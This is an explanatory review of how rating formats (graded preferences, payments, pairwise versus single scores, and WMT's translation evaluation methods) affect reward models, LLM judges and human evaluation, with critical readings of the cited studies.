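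In experiments with two small models, finer grades raised accuracy on RewardBench. A Llama model with about 1 billion parameters scored 76.7% with forced choices, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters scored 82.4% with forced choices and 85.8% with either three or five levels.

But the labels came from a larger reward model, and the researchers sampled them to satisfy the assumption. A simulated forced choice on a pair with an 80% share was therefore wrong one time in five. A human rater who can reliably choose the answer they slightly prefer would make fewer mistakes, so the grades would add less information.

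To make human labels fit the theory, Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the reply. Raters would then have to predict what other people think. The label would also measure how many people prefer a reply rather than how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a typo to the same reply with one, so a rater following the instruction would have to use a grade above "slightly better" for a trivial difference.

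*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes margins, weights and soft labels such as 0.75 as arbitrary, because developers don't derive these numbers from a model of how people assign grades. It proposes ordinal regression, which applies the threshold model to score gaps and estimates the thresholds from the data. If raters reserve "much better" for extreme cases, the estimated threshold for that grade will be higher. Liu and colleagues had earlier argued against models with extra parameters for ties and grades, saying they would be hard to tune, but that objection is much weaker if training learns the parameters together with the scores.

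### Grades as amounts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that alignment needs cardinal feedback, meaning numbers that can be added and compared across prompts. In their example, model B gives the better answer to two out of three prompts, but only in style. On the third prompt, model A avoids a serious medical error. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, although B wins more comparisons.

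No training method that uses only which answer is preferred, and not by how much, can always find the best model. The proof uses two models, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree about which model is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers supply identical comparisons, so any such method picks the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong model. Comparisons can still be useful, because the proof only rules out a method that is right for every possible set of preferences.

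A handful of grades does not fully solve this problem, because the result can depend on how much weight each grade gets, and the grades alone don't determine the right weights. Suppose A is much better on one prompt and B is better on two others. With the weights that Wang and colleagues used, 3 for "much better" and 2 for "better", B wins by 4 to 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier scheme in which GPT-4o assigned the grades and the weights were 10 and 3, which would put A ahead by 10 to 6. (The paper calls these numbers margins but multiplies the loss by them, so they are weights.)

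Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. Labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing between the replies. The training loss is the squared-error loss described above, with the stated payment as the target.

This approach also addresses a weakness of inferring the strength of a preference from votes. Nearly everyone will choose a reply without a spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs about the same score gap, because it measures strength by how many raters agree.

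Whitfill and Slocum had labelers choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, then checked which model each training method would favor. The method using payments matched the labeler's choice in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This is good evidence that the payments carried information about what the labelers valued, because their choice between whole models was a separate judgment.

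The results from full training are weaker. The chatbot trained on payments favoured the preferred reply 51.6% of the time, about as often as the DPO chatbot at 51.1%. When larger payments counted for more, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, where it was right 55.6% of the time compared with 66.7% for DPO. If the payments reflect what matters, that is a sensible trade-off. It beat GPT-4 on 5.9% of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.8% for DPO. That is about 30 wins against 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

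### Raters who use the scale differently

Differences between raters can distort both grades and payments. Suppose one rater marks 50% of preferences "much better", 30% "better" and 20% "slightly better", while another sees the same differences between answers but marks 10%, 30% and 60%. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the first rater's average comparison counts 2.4 times as much as the second's. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, it counts 1.5 times as much. The tastes of raters who use strong labels more often then have more influence on the reward model, a problem that plain preferences avoid.

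Raters in Wang and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on which answer was better and by how much, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Filtering out annotations that disagreed raised kappa to 0.88, but such filtering is bound to raise agreement, so the higher value does not show that the raters shared a scale.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, so someone who names sums between $10 and $50 has no more influence than someone who names sums between $1 and $5. This works if the labelers see similar mixtures of pairs. If one labeler got the pairs whose answers differed most, the correction would remove real information. The payments were also hypothetical, so labelers could name sums they would never spend.

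*ResponseRank* compares preference strengths only within a group, such as one annotator's preferences, so it does not matter whether one person's "clear" is stronger than another's "slight". However, an annotator who marks almost everything "clear" supplies few usable comparisons.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the default margin is still the grade's number, so every step between grades is the same size for every rater. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that DPO and similar methods usually apply one fixed sensitivity to all comparisons, which in effect assumes that every rater was equally decisive on every prompt.

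## The same answers scored singly and compared in pairs

Researchers have had people and LLM judges score answers one at a time and also compare the same answers in pairs, and the two kinds of rating often don't match. If both recorded a rater's impression of quality, the answer with the higher score should also win the comparison, and the reason for the mismatch is harder to identify than it seems.

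### The first large test

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had the language model Alpaca-7B write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and also picked the better answer in 46,500 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did both tasks for 500 of the pairs.

The researchers then turned the scores into rankings. An answer that scored 5 beat one that scored 4, and equal scores made a tie. They counted a pair as consistent only if this result matched the direct comparison, so a tie in one format and a winner in the other counted as inconsistent. By that standard, the two formats gave inconsistent results on 59% of pairs rated by people and 58% of those rated by GPT-3.5.

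| Scores and comparisons give | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| The same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| A tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| A tie in one and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the contradictions involve a tie, and outright reversals are much rarer. When both formats named a winner, they named the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5. Overall agreement is still weak. The two formats matched on 41% of pairs for people and 42% for GPT-3.5, and they would have matched on 33% and 38% if the two sets of results had been unrelated but contained the same shares of wins and ties.

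Ties also came about differently in the two formats. Workers comparing two answers saw a tie button marked "Use Sparingly", but nothing discouraged them from giving equal scores when they scored answers singly. GPT-3.5 had no tie option when it compared answers, so the 47% of pairs counted as ties are all cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers.

One group of 13 workers gave the scores and another group of 13 made the comparisons, so the human figure doesn't show people contradicting themselves. No one collected the same kind of rating twice to measure how much of the disagreement was ordinary noise. If raters picked the better answer 78% of the time in each format, with independent errors, the two formats would agree on the winner 66% of the time ($0.78^2 + 0.22^2$), which matches the human result.

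The closest thing to a baseline is the agreement between one worker's comparisons and the majority of three others, which was 62.7% with half credit when only one side called a tie. With the same half credit, the scores and comparisons in the table's human results agreed 63.1% of the time. Switching formats therefore lowered agreement about as much as switching workers. The format may still have had some effect, since the scores and the comparisons each pooled three workers' ratings, which should be steadier than one worker's.

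Bansal and colleagues also had raters score both answers side by side from 1 to 7. The rankings from these scores disagreed with those from the separate scores on 58% of 500 comparisons. Forced choice can't explain the disagreement, because raters didn't have to name a winner in either case. Seeing the answers together may have changed what raters paid attention to, or the scores may have been so noisy that a second set of separate scores would have disagreed with the first just as often.

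The workers' explanations are some evidence that the two groups paid attention to different things. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". One answer was short but had no blank. The other told a rambling story and then gave away the solution. Workers who scored the answers separately gave the short one about 4 and the story about 2, mostly because of the rules the story broke. Two of the three workers who compared the answers chose the story, one of them because the short answer was "kind of boring in comparison".

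### Evaluation that favours its own format

The format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared answers directly, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers selected by the score-trained model won 39.2% of the time, a gain of 5.3 points, and those selected by the comparison-trained model won 45.1%, a gain of 11.2. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were 5.0 points for the score-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. The comparison-trained model therefore had a clear lead only when people compared answers directly. The score-trained model's 0.7-point lead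 under separate scoring could easily be chance with 553 instructions.

The reversal was clearer when the researchers used a different network for the reward models and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The comparison-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons, and the score-trained one led by 47.7% to 42.0% under scores. A reversal also appeared when they converted the scores to pairs before training. Both reward models then learned with the same loss, so the difference must come from the ratings themselves. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may overestimate how much the training helped, because the system has partly learned to do well in that format.

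### Adding a distraction

An experimenter can find out more by changing one feature of an answer and checking how often the verdict changes in each format. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual claims, even false ones. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored the answers separately. The results were similar for all four judges and all three styles.

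Only the losing answer was rewritten, so any verdict that changed, for whatever reason, counted as a gain for the rewritten answer. A plain paraphrase of the loser would have shown how many of the flips came from the new style and how many from rewording alone. MT-Bench answers also have no agreed level of quality, and some readers might reasonably find a more confident answer better.

A second experiment avoids the problem of unknown quality. The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program can check, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. Both answers in a pair followed all three, but one had a distracting style. When the judges scored each answer singly, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the two answers directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although their instructions allowed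 ties and a tie was the right verdict.

When one answer broke some of the rules, both single scoring and pairwise comparison usually identified the better answer. Rewriting the worse answer to sound assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when that answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed the accuracy of the single scores.

Tripathi and colleagues also used the trick to move models up a leaderboard. They took the three lowest-ranked of six models and made their answers more assertive. Those models climbed considerably under pairwise comparison but moved less under single scores. The single-score ranking was more stable, but not obviously more accurate. Before any rewriting, it had GPT-4 in the bottom three, below the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

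### When comparison helps and when it hurts

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares the formats on two collections with human labels. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but departs from it. MT-Bench has ordinary chatbot answers. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored singly | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared |
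|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Judges were more accurate on ordinary pairs when they compared the answers than when they scored them singly, but less accurate on misleading pairs. Part of comparison's advantage on MT-Bench could come from ties, because the judges gave whole-number scores there and equal scores leave no winner. But comparison was also more accurate on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench, where the researchers weighted the possible scores by their probabilities and averaged them to avoid most ties. GPT-4 was right on 96% of those pairs when comparing and 89% when scoring.

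On misleading pairs, the harm from comparing answers fell from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest. These models are all old now, so the size of the effect may be different for current judges.

GPT-3.5, the weakest judge, scored 36% when it saw both answers. Guessing would give 50%, so it systematically preferred the wrong answer. The researchers asked it to explain the strengths and weaknesses of each answer before deciding, then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, it had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

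Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer without seeing the other and then use both analyses to pick a winner. GPT-3.5's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 36% to 54%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 68% to 78%. As a control, they asked for the same separate analyses but left both answers in view. Accuracy reached only 38% and 69%. The judge had to pick a winner in every version, so the improvement came from keeping the other answer out of sight during the analysis. PRePair did not help on ordinary pairs, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 67% to 64%.

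### Winners with almost equal scores

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks in areas such as coding, writing and ethics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times in random order and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

The answers had similar average scores, 9.3 and 9.4. On a typical task, the two average scores differed by 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges usually named a winner. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can magnify differences that don't exist. However, the judges could call a tie, so this was not strictly a forced choice.

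The small gaps are also better evidence of a difference than they seem. The study's significance test checks whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks. If a judge clearly preferred one model on half the tasks and the other on the rest, the test would show no significant difference. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the gap between two averages of 50 scores each has a standard error of about 0.12. If no task had a real gap, the measured gaps would still average about 0.10 in size because of noise. Both judges' gaps were larger than that.

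If the verdicts were mostly noise, they should also have changed often. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common one. That average conceals a split between tasks:

- GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10.
- Each judge departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 tasks.
- On the worst task, GPT-4.1-mini did so 56% of the time, which is possible because there were three options.

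A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. Reaching 95% agreement took a majority vote of 11 verdicts on average, and more than 50 on the less stable half of the tasks. Removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

A judge can be consistent and still be biased. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini, and the two answers were shown in random order. Yagubyan interprets the result as a preference for the answer shown first, but if the study recorded verdicts by answer and not by position, the judge may have been favouring its own model's writing. Yagubyan acknowledges this possibility.

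Larger tests show that the mismatch between formats grows when answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges on 650 questions, each with six answers. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the higher-scored answer also won the comparison 46% to 78% of the time, depending on the judge. When all six came from the same model, the range was 20% to 42%. If the two formats picked winners independently, they would agree half the time, so many of these mismatches must be ties in one of the formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its comparisons on only 33% of the close pairs, although its comparisons gave the same result on 75% of them when the order of the answers was swapped.

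Finer scores remove some of the conflict. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), scores on a five-point scale conflicted with comparisons on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o. Using a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 15% and 23%. Most of the conflicts remained, so coarse scales are only part of the cause.

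### Three explanations

Comparison may reveal small but real differences. Two answers can both deserve a 9 when a rater sees them separately, while a direct comparison shows that one of them skips a step. If so, comparisons should be right more often than scores on pairs where the better answer is known. Comparisons were more accurate on the ordinary pairs in Jeong and colleagues' study, and the √2 advantage of two-alternative forced choice in detection experiments is another reason to expect this.

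Alternatively, comparison may make raters attend to different features, such as a livelier tone. Their verdicts should then be stable when repeated but predictably wrong whenever those features favour the worse answer. The misleading pairs show this pattern, as do the pairs in which both answers followed every rule. The PRePair control is the strongest evidence, because it changed what the judge could see while it analysed an answer and left the final choice the same. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, its verdicts changed with the order of the answers 16% less often, which suggests that it had been changing its criteria from pair to pair.

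Having to pick a winner may also lead raters to choose at random. If so, their verdicts should change when they repeat a comparison, and should favour each answer about equally often. GPT-3.5 reversed its verdict on 47% of Alpaca pairs when the order of the answers changed. This fits only partly, since a judge that always prefers the first answer would also reverse its verdict. The unstable tasks in Yagubyan's study fit better. But random choice can't explain an accuracy of 36%, or 50 identical verdicts in a row.

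All three probably happen, on different pairs. To measure how much each contributes, the same raters would have to judge answers of known quality in four ways: scoring them separately, scoring them side by side, choosing a winner with a tie option, and choosing a winner without one. They would need to do each task at least twice, and some answers should differ only by a neutral paraphrase. None of these studies did all of this. Bansal and colleagues collected side-by-side scores but had no repeats or known right answers. Yagubyan had many repeats but no known right answers. Jeong and colleagues had human labels but did not test whether verdicts changed on repetition.

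### How much the disagreements matter

A disagreement between single scores and pairwise choices distorts a ranking more when the answers are far apart in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, two nearly equal answers should each win about half the time, so an inconsistent verdict on them is expected and hardly changes the ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested this with six LLM judges on 200 school texts and 200 student essays that teachers or other human raters had already assessed.

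On the school texts, the judge Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. The rankings from their verdicts still matched the human ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across all judges and both collections, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on the quarter of pairs that were furthest apart (0.90), but only weakly with consistency on the closest quarter (0.25).

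By this reasoning, much of the 58% or 59% disagreement in Bansal and colleagues' data may be harmless for ranking. When workers' scores and comparisons favored different answers, the two answers' scores differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 when the scores and comparisons agreed. That difference is small, so the conflicts weren't confined to near-ties. Random errors on close pairs also average out over many comparisons, but a shared preference for assertive answers does not. If one chatbot always writes more assertively than another, it gains a little on every close pair, and more votes make the wrong ranking look more certain.

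## Machine translation contests that changed their rating format

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has run contests between translation systems since 2006. Systems translate the same texts, people rate the results, and the organisers publish a ranking for each pair of languages. Lopez (2012) points out that these rankings are also the standard for grading automatic metrics (programs that score translations without a human rater). A rating format that puts systems in the wrong order can therefore also make the wrong metric look best.

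| Years | Main format | What a rater does |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2007 | Adequacy and fluency | Grades how much of the meaning a translation keeps and how well it reads |
| 2008–2016 | Ranking | Puts up to five translations of a sentence in order |
| 2017–2023 | Direct assessment | Scores one translation from 0 to 100 |
| 2024–2025 | Error Span Annotation (ESA) | Marks the errors in a translation, then scores it from 0 to 100 |
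| 2026 | Contrastive ESA | Does the same for three translations side by side |

### From ranking to a slider

WMT switched to ranking because ranking took less effort than grading adequacy and fluency, and raters agreed more, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). In 2016, the format's last year, a rater saw a sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of up to five unnamed systems, and ranked the outputs from 1 to 5, with ties allowed (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*).

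A ranking of five outputs gives ten pairwise results. The 32,499 rankings collected in 2016 gave 569,287 pairwise results, more than ten per ranking, because systems often produced identical sentences and a sentence's rank counted for every system that produced it. The organisers used a version of TrueSkill to turn these results into one score per system. The number of results overstates the evidence because they are not all independent: if a rater puts A above B and B above C, A is necessarily above C.

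The main complaint was that ranks, like pairwise votes, do not measure absolute quality. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had tested a continuous scale with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, using quality checks that did not depend on agreement with experts. This method became direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation next to a reference and scores it on a slider from 0 to 100.

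Because people use sliders differently, WMT standardised the scores. If rater $r$ has an average score of $\mu_r$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, a score of $x$ becomes

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

and a system's score is the average of its $z$ values. Suppose a lenient rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and a strict one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A 78 from the lenient rater becomes −0.2, while a 60 from the strict rater becomes +0.5.

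Like Whitfill and Slocum's adjustment of payments, this correction works only if raters see similar mixtures of items. It also loses some of the information about absolute quality that the slider was meant to provide, because a $z$ of 0 means "average for this rater" whether the translations were good or bad.

WMT tried direct assessment, in which raters score translations with a slider, alongside ranking in 2016. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) reported a high correlation between the two and estimated that the slider needed at most half the rating time. Ranking took about 500 minutes per system and covered about 1,500 translations, or 20 seconds each, while 500 slider scores took 150 minutes, or 18 seconds each. Nearly all of the saving came from needing a third as many judgments.

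When the format changed from ranking to a slider, the raters also changed, from researchers on the competing teams to crowd workers. The results still agreed, which suggests that neither change mattered much for the systems of the time, unless the two effects happened to cancel out. But *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that the studies supporting crowd workers used older, weaker systems. This matters because it may take a translator to compare two fluent translations, even though almost anyone can tell a garbled sentence from a readable one.

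### Experts who mark errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested whether crowd scores still worked for strong systems. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which raters highlight each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Raters give no overall score. A formula computes it from the errors, in its simplest form as

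$$\text{score} = -5 \times \text{major errors} - 1 \times \text{minor errors}.$$

Professional translators who could see whole documents marked the errors of the top systems from the 2020 WMT contest in two language pairs. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and clearly favoured human translations over machine output. Some automatic metrics also outperformed the crowd workers, so a contest that graded metrics against crowd scores could penalise a metric for being right when the crowd was wrong. WMT's contest for metrics began using this method of marking errors, called MQM, in 2021.

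This did not isolate the effect of the format, because the experts marked errors instead of giving a score, but they also had different training from the crowd and saw more context. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* treats the choice of raters and the amount of context as separate influences, and predicted that raters would judge machine translations less favourably if they saw full documents. Either the raters or the context could have changed the ranking even if everyone had kept using the slider.

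The 2023 contest allows a somewhat closer comparison, because professionals gave the direct assessments too. For English to German, the human translation ranked first under MQM, significantly ahead of every system, but only in the second group under direct assessment. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that direct assessment is more sensitive to fluency and style problems, which made up 60% of the errors that MQM raters marked in the human translation. MQM's formula weights a minor error a fifth as much as a major one, whereas a rater using a direct assessment slider can subtract any amount for awkward wording.

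### Marking errors before giving a score

MQM requires trained experts, who can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers and are unavailable for some languages. Rating a segment with MQM can cost about ten times as much as with direct assessment. The score also depends on the length of the text. A passage with two major errors scores −10, and two copies of that passage score −20, although the translation is no worse.

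ESA drops the error categories and brings back the slider. A rater marks each error as minor or major and then, with the marks still visible, scores the segment from 0 to 100. The system's score is the average of the segment scores, so the marks affect it only by influencing the scores raters give.

Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Bilingual annotators did one round of ESA and translators did another. Ten professionals with MQM experience did the MQM round. They used WMT's earlier MQM ratings as the standard. Kocmi and colleagues also replaced part of some translations with random words to see whether raters would notice.

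| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per paragraph, averaged over annotators | 34 s | 49 s |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Correlation between different groups of annotators | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with the same annotators two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation with the same annotators two months later | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Damaged translation scored below the original | 86% | 78% |
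| Inserted nonsense marked as an error | 56% | 76% |

The 13 competitors form 78 pairs, so each format ranked four pairs differently from the standard. ESA produced an equally good ranking in about a third less time, with annotators who had no MQM training. Its advantage in agreement is less certain, because the two ESA groups used the same software and saw the translations in the same order, but the two MQM groups did not, which probably lowered MQM's figure. When annotators repeated their own work, ESA was more consistent on one measure and less consistent on the other.

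The final score is worth collecting. ESA raters often left the nonsense in the damaged translations unmarked but still gave those translations lower scores. When the researchers ignored the scores and ranked systems by applying an MQM-style formula to the ESA marks, the ranking moved further from the standard.

### The same format with different raters

Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's annotators had marked 3.37 on the same translations with the same format. The two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00, so the number of errors marked depended far more on who the annotators were than on whether they used ESA or MQM.

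But the two MQM groups still agreed on the order of 74 of the 78 system pairs. In the threshold model, strict and lenient annotators draw the line between "acceptable" and "error" in different places. If each group uses the same line for every system, the ranking can stay the same across groups, but a statement about absolute quality, such as "one error every two paragraphs", depends on which group did the rating.

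*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap with ESA. It introduces RATE, a procedure in which highly skilled professional translators mark errors. The ESA marks from WMT covered only 21% of the errors these translators found, while a separate set of ESA marks covered 52%. Two automatic systems covered 33–44%, more than WMT's human annotators. The RATE translators missed about a third of the errors in the separate ESA set, so their list was also incomplete.

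In 2025 WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain that ESA should be more robust than direct assessment because raters choose a score just after marking the errors. Raters included professional translators, university students and paid members of an online platform. The average time per segment ranged from 23 seconds for Ukrainian to 101 for Italian, and the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. To measure differences between raters, the organisers gave everyone working on a language pair one identical task.

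The contest asked for Serbian translations in Cyrillic, one of the language's two alphabets. A check of the results found that annotators had marked whole passages as errors for being in Latin letters, then given them anywhere from 10 to 90 points on the slider. These scores reflected how much each annotator cared about the alphabet. Such a task can expose this problem but not solve it, and two systems may have ranked too low as a result.

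In 2025, human translations reached the top group in both MQM language pairs, but in only 4 of the 13 ESA pairs that included a human translation. This fits Freitag and colleagues' finding that expert error marking favours human translators. But the result is weak evidence about the format, because the MQM pairs also differed from the ESA pairs in languages and annotators. If human translations had a 4 in 13 chance of reaching the top group in every pair, they would reach it in both MQM pairs about 9% of the time.

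### Three translations at once

WMT changed the format again for 2026. Scores given to isolated translations are noisy, and a rater who sees one translation at a time must reread the source for each. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore places several translations of a document side by side. Raters mark errors in each translation and score it from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a description for every range. A score of 45 to 60, for example, means the translation is usable only after substantial revision. The format shows competing translations together, as the old rankings did, but each system's result is still a simple average of its scores.

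The main experiment separates the effect of the format from differences between raters better than the earlier comparisons did, because the same professional translators worked with one, two, three and four translations per screen. They saw different documents in each format. They rated English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and one human translator, using texts from the 2025 contest.

| Translations per screen | Time per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
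|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 0.80 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three translations per screen cut annotation time by 31% and increased agreement between them, but barely changed ranking stability, which is the correlation between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it. Raters spent 13% less time per error and marked about a fifth fewer errors, which together account for the time saved. Zouhar and colleagues expected comparison to help raters notice mistakes, and the lower count does not support that. The marks raters did make might still be more accurate, but the experiment had no list of true errors to check them against.

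A smaller experiment tested the new instructions and scale with only one translation on screen. The average gap between annotators was 13.4 points, down from 15.9 with standard ESA. Annotators took longer, at 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, and stability was unchanged. Clearer descriptions of the scores can therefore improve agreement even when annotators don't compare translations.

The rating format affected the human translation's standing less than other changes did. In the 2025 contest, the human translation came first for English to Japanese, 3.4 points ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, it was fifth out of ten and 4.9 points behind Gemini when raters saw one translation at a time, and third and 1.9 points behind when they saw three. Showing three translations instead of one therefore narrowed the gap by 3 points. The gap shifted by more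 than 8 points between the contest and the one-at-a-time version of the experiment, which used different annotators, fewer texts and new instructions.

WMT (2026) adopted the version with three translations per screen. The organisers also planned to have people rate nearly every entry, instead of first eliminating some with automatic metrics, and to choose which translations to rate as results came in. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 383 annotators and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the released ratings.

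That plan could make random grouping a weaker safeguard. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scores about half a point lower when a stronger one is on the same screen, and they rely on random grouping to spread this penalty evenly. If weak systems appear less often as the contest goes on, the remaining systems will appear alongside stronger ones more often and lose slightly more. Half a point would rarely matter between systems whose scores are far apart, but in 2025 the top two for English to Ukrainian were only 0.3 points apart.

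## LLM judges given different number scales

When WMT changed its rating format, the raters, texts or instructions often changed too. With an LLM judge, a researcher can change only the numbers in the prompt and have the same model score the same texts again. Four studies from 2026 mainly did this, and their results favour different scales.

### Scores out of 5, 10 and 100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six LLMs scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so they could give 3.7 out of 5 as the equivalent of 74 out of 100.

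The main measure was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much items differ from one another with how much raters differ about the same item:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}})/k}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters in the average. The ICC is 1 when all raters give each item the same score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater always scores a point higher than another. To measure agreement between people and LLMs, Li and colleagues treated the average human score and the average LLM score as scores from two single raters. They also calculated the average gap between those two scores as a share of the scale's length.

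| Scale | People and LLMs (ICC) | Average gap | Among the 12 people (ICC) | Among the 6 LLMs (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The study concludes that the 0–5 scale matches people's ratings best, but its lead over 0–100 could easily be chance, because an ICC of 0.85 from 150 items has a standard error of roughly 0.02. When the researchers reran two of the models at four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), 0–5 was the best scale in five of the eight cases and tied for best in one. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across those runs, a wider spread than any gap between scales in the table.

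The weak result for 0–10 may come from the human raters. The LLMs agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the others. But the ICC among the male students fell to 0.84, from 0.90 on both other scales, while the ICC among the female students stayed at 0.93. The LLMs' agreement with the men dropped from 0.84 on the 0–5 scale to 0.75 on the 0–10 scale, while their agreement with the women dropped only from 0.83 to 0.81. Each group had only six students, so one or two erratic raters could have caused the drop among the men.

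The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–5 on four of the six benchmarks, 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot answers.

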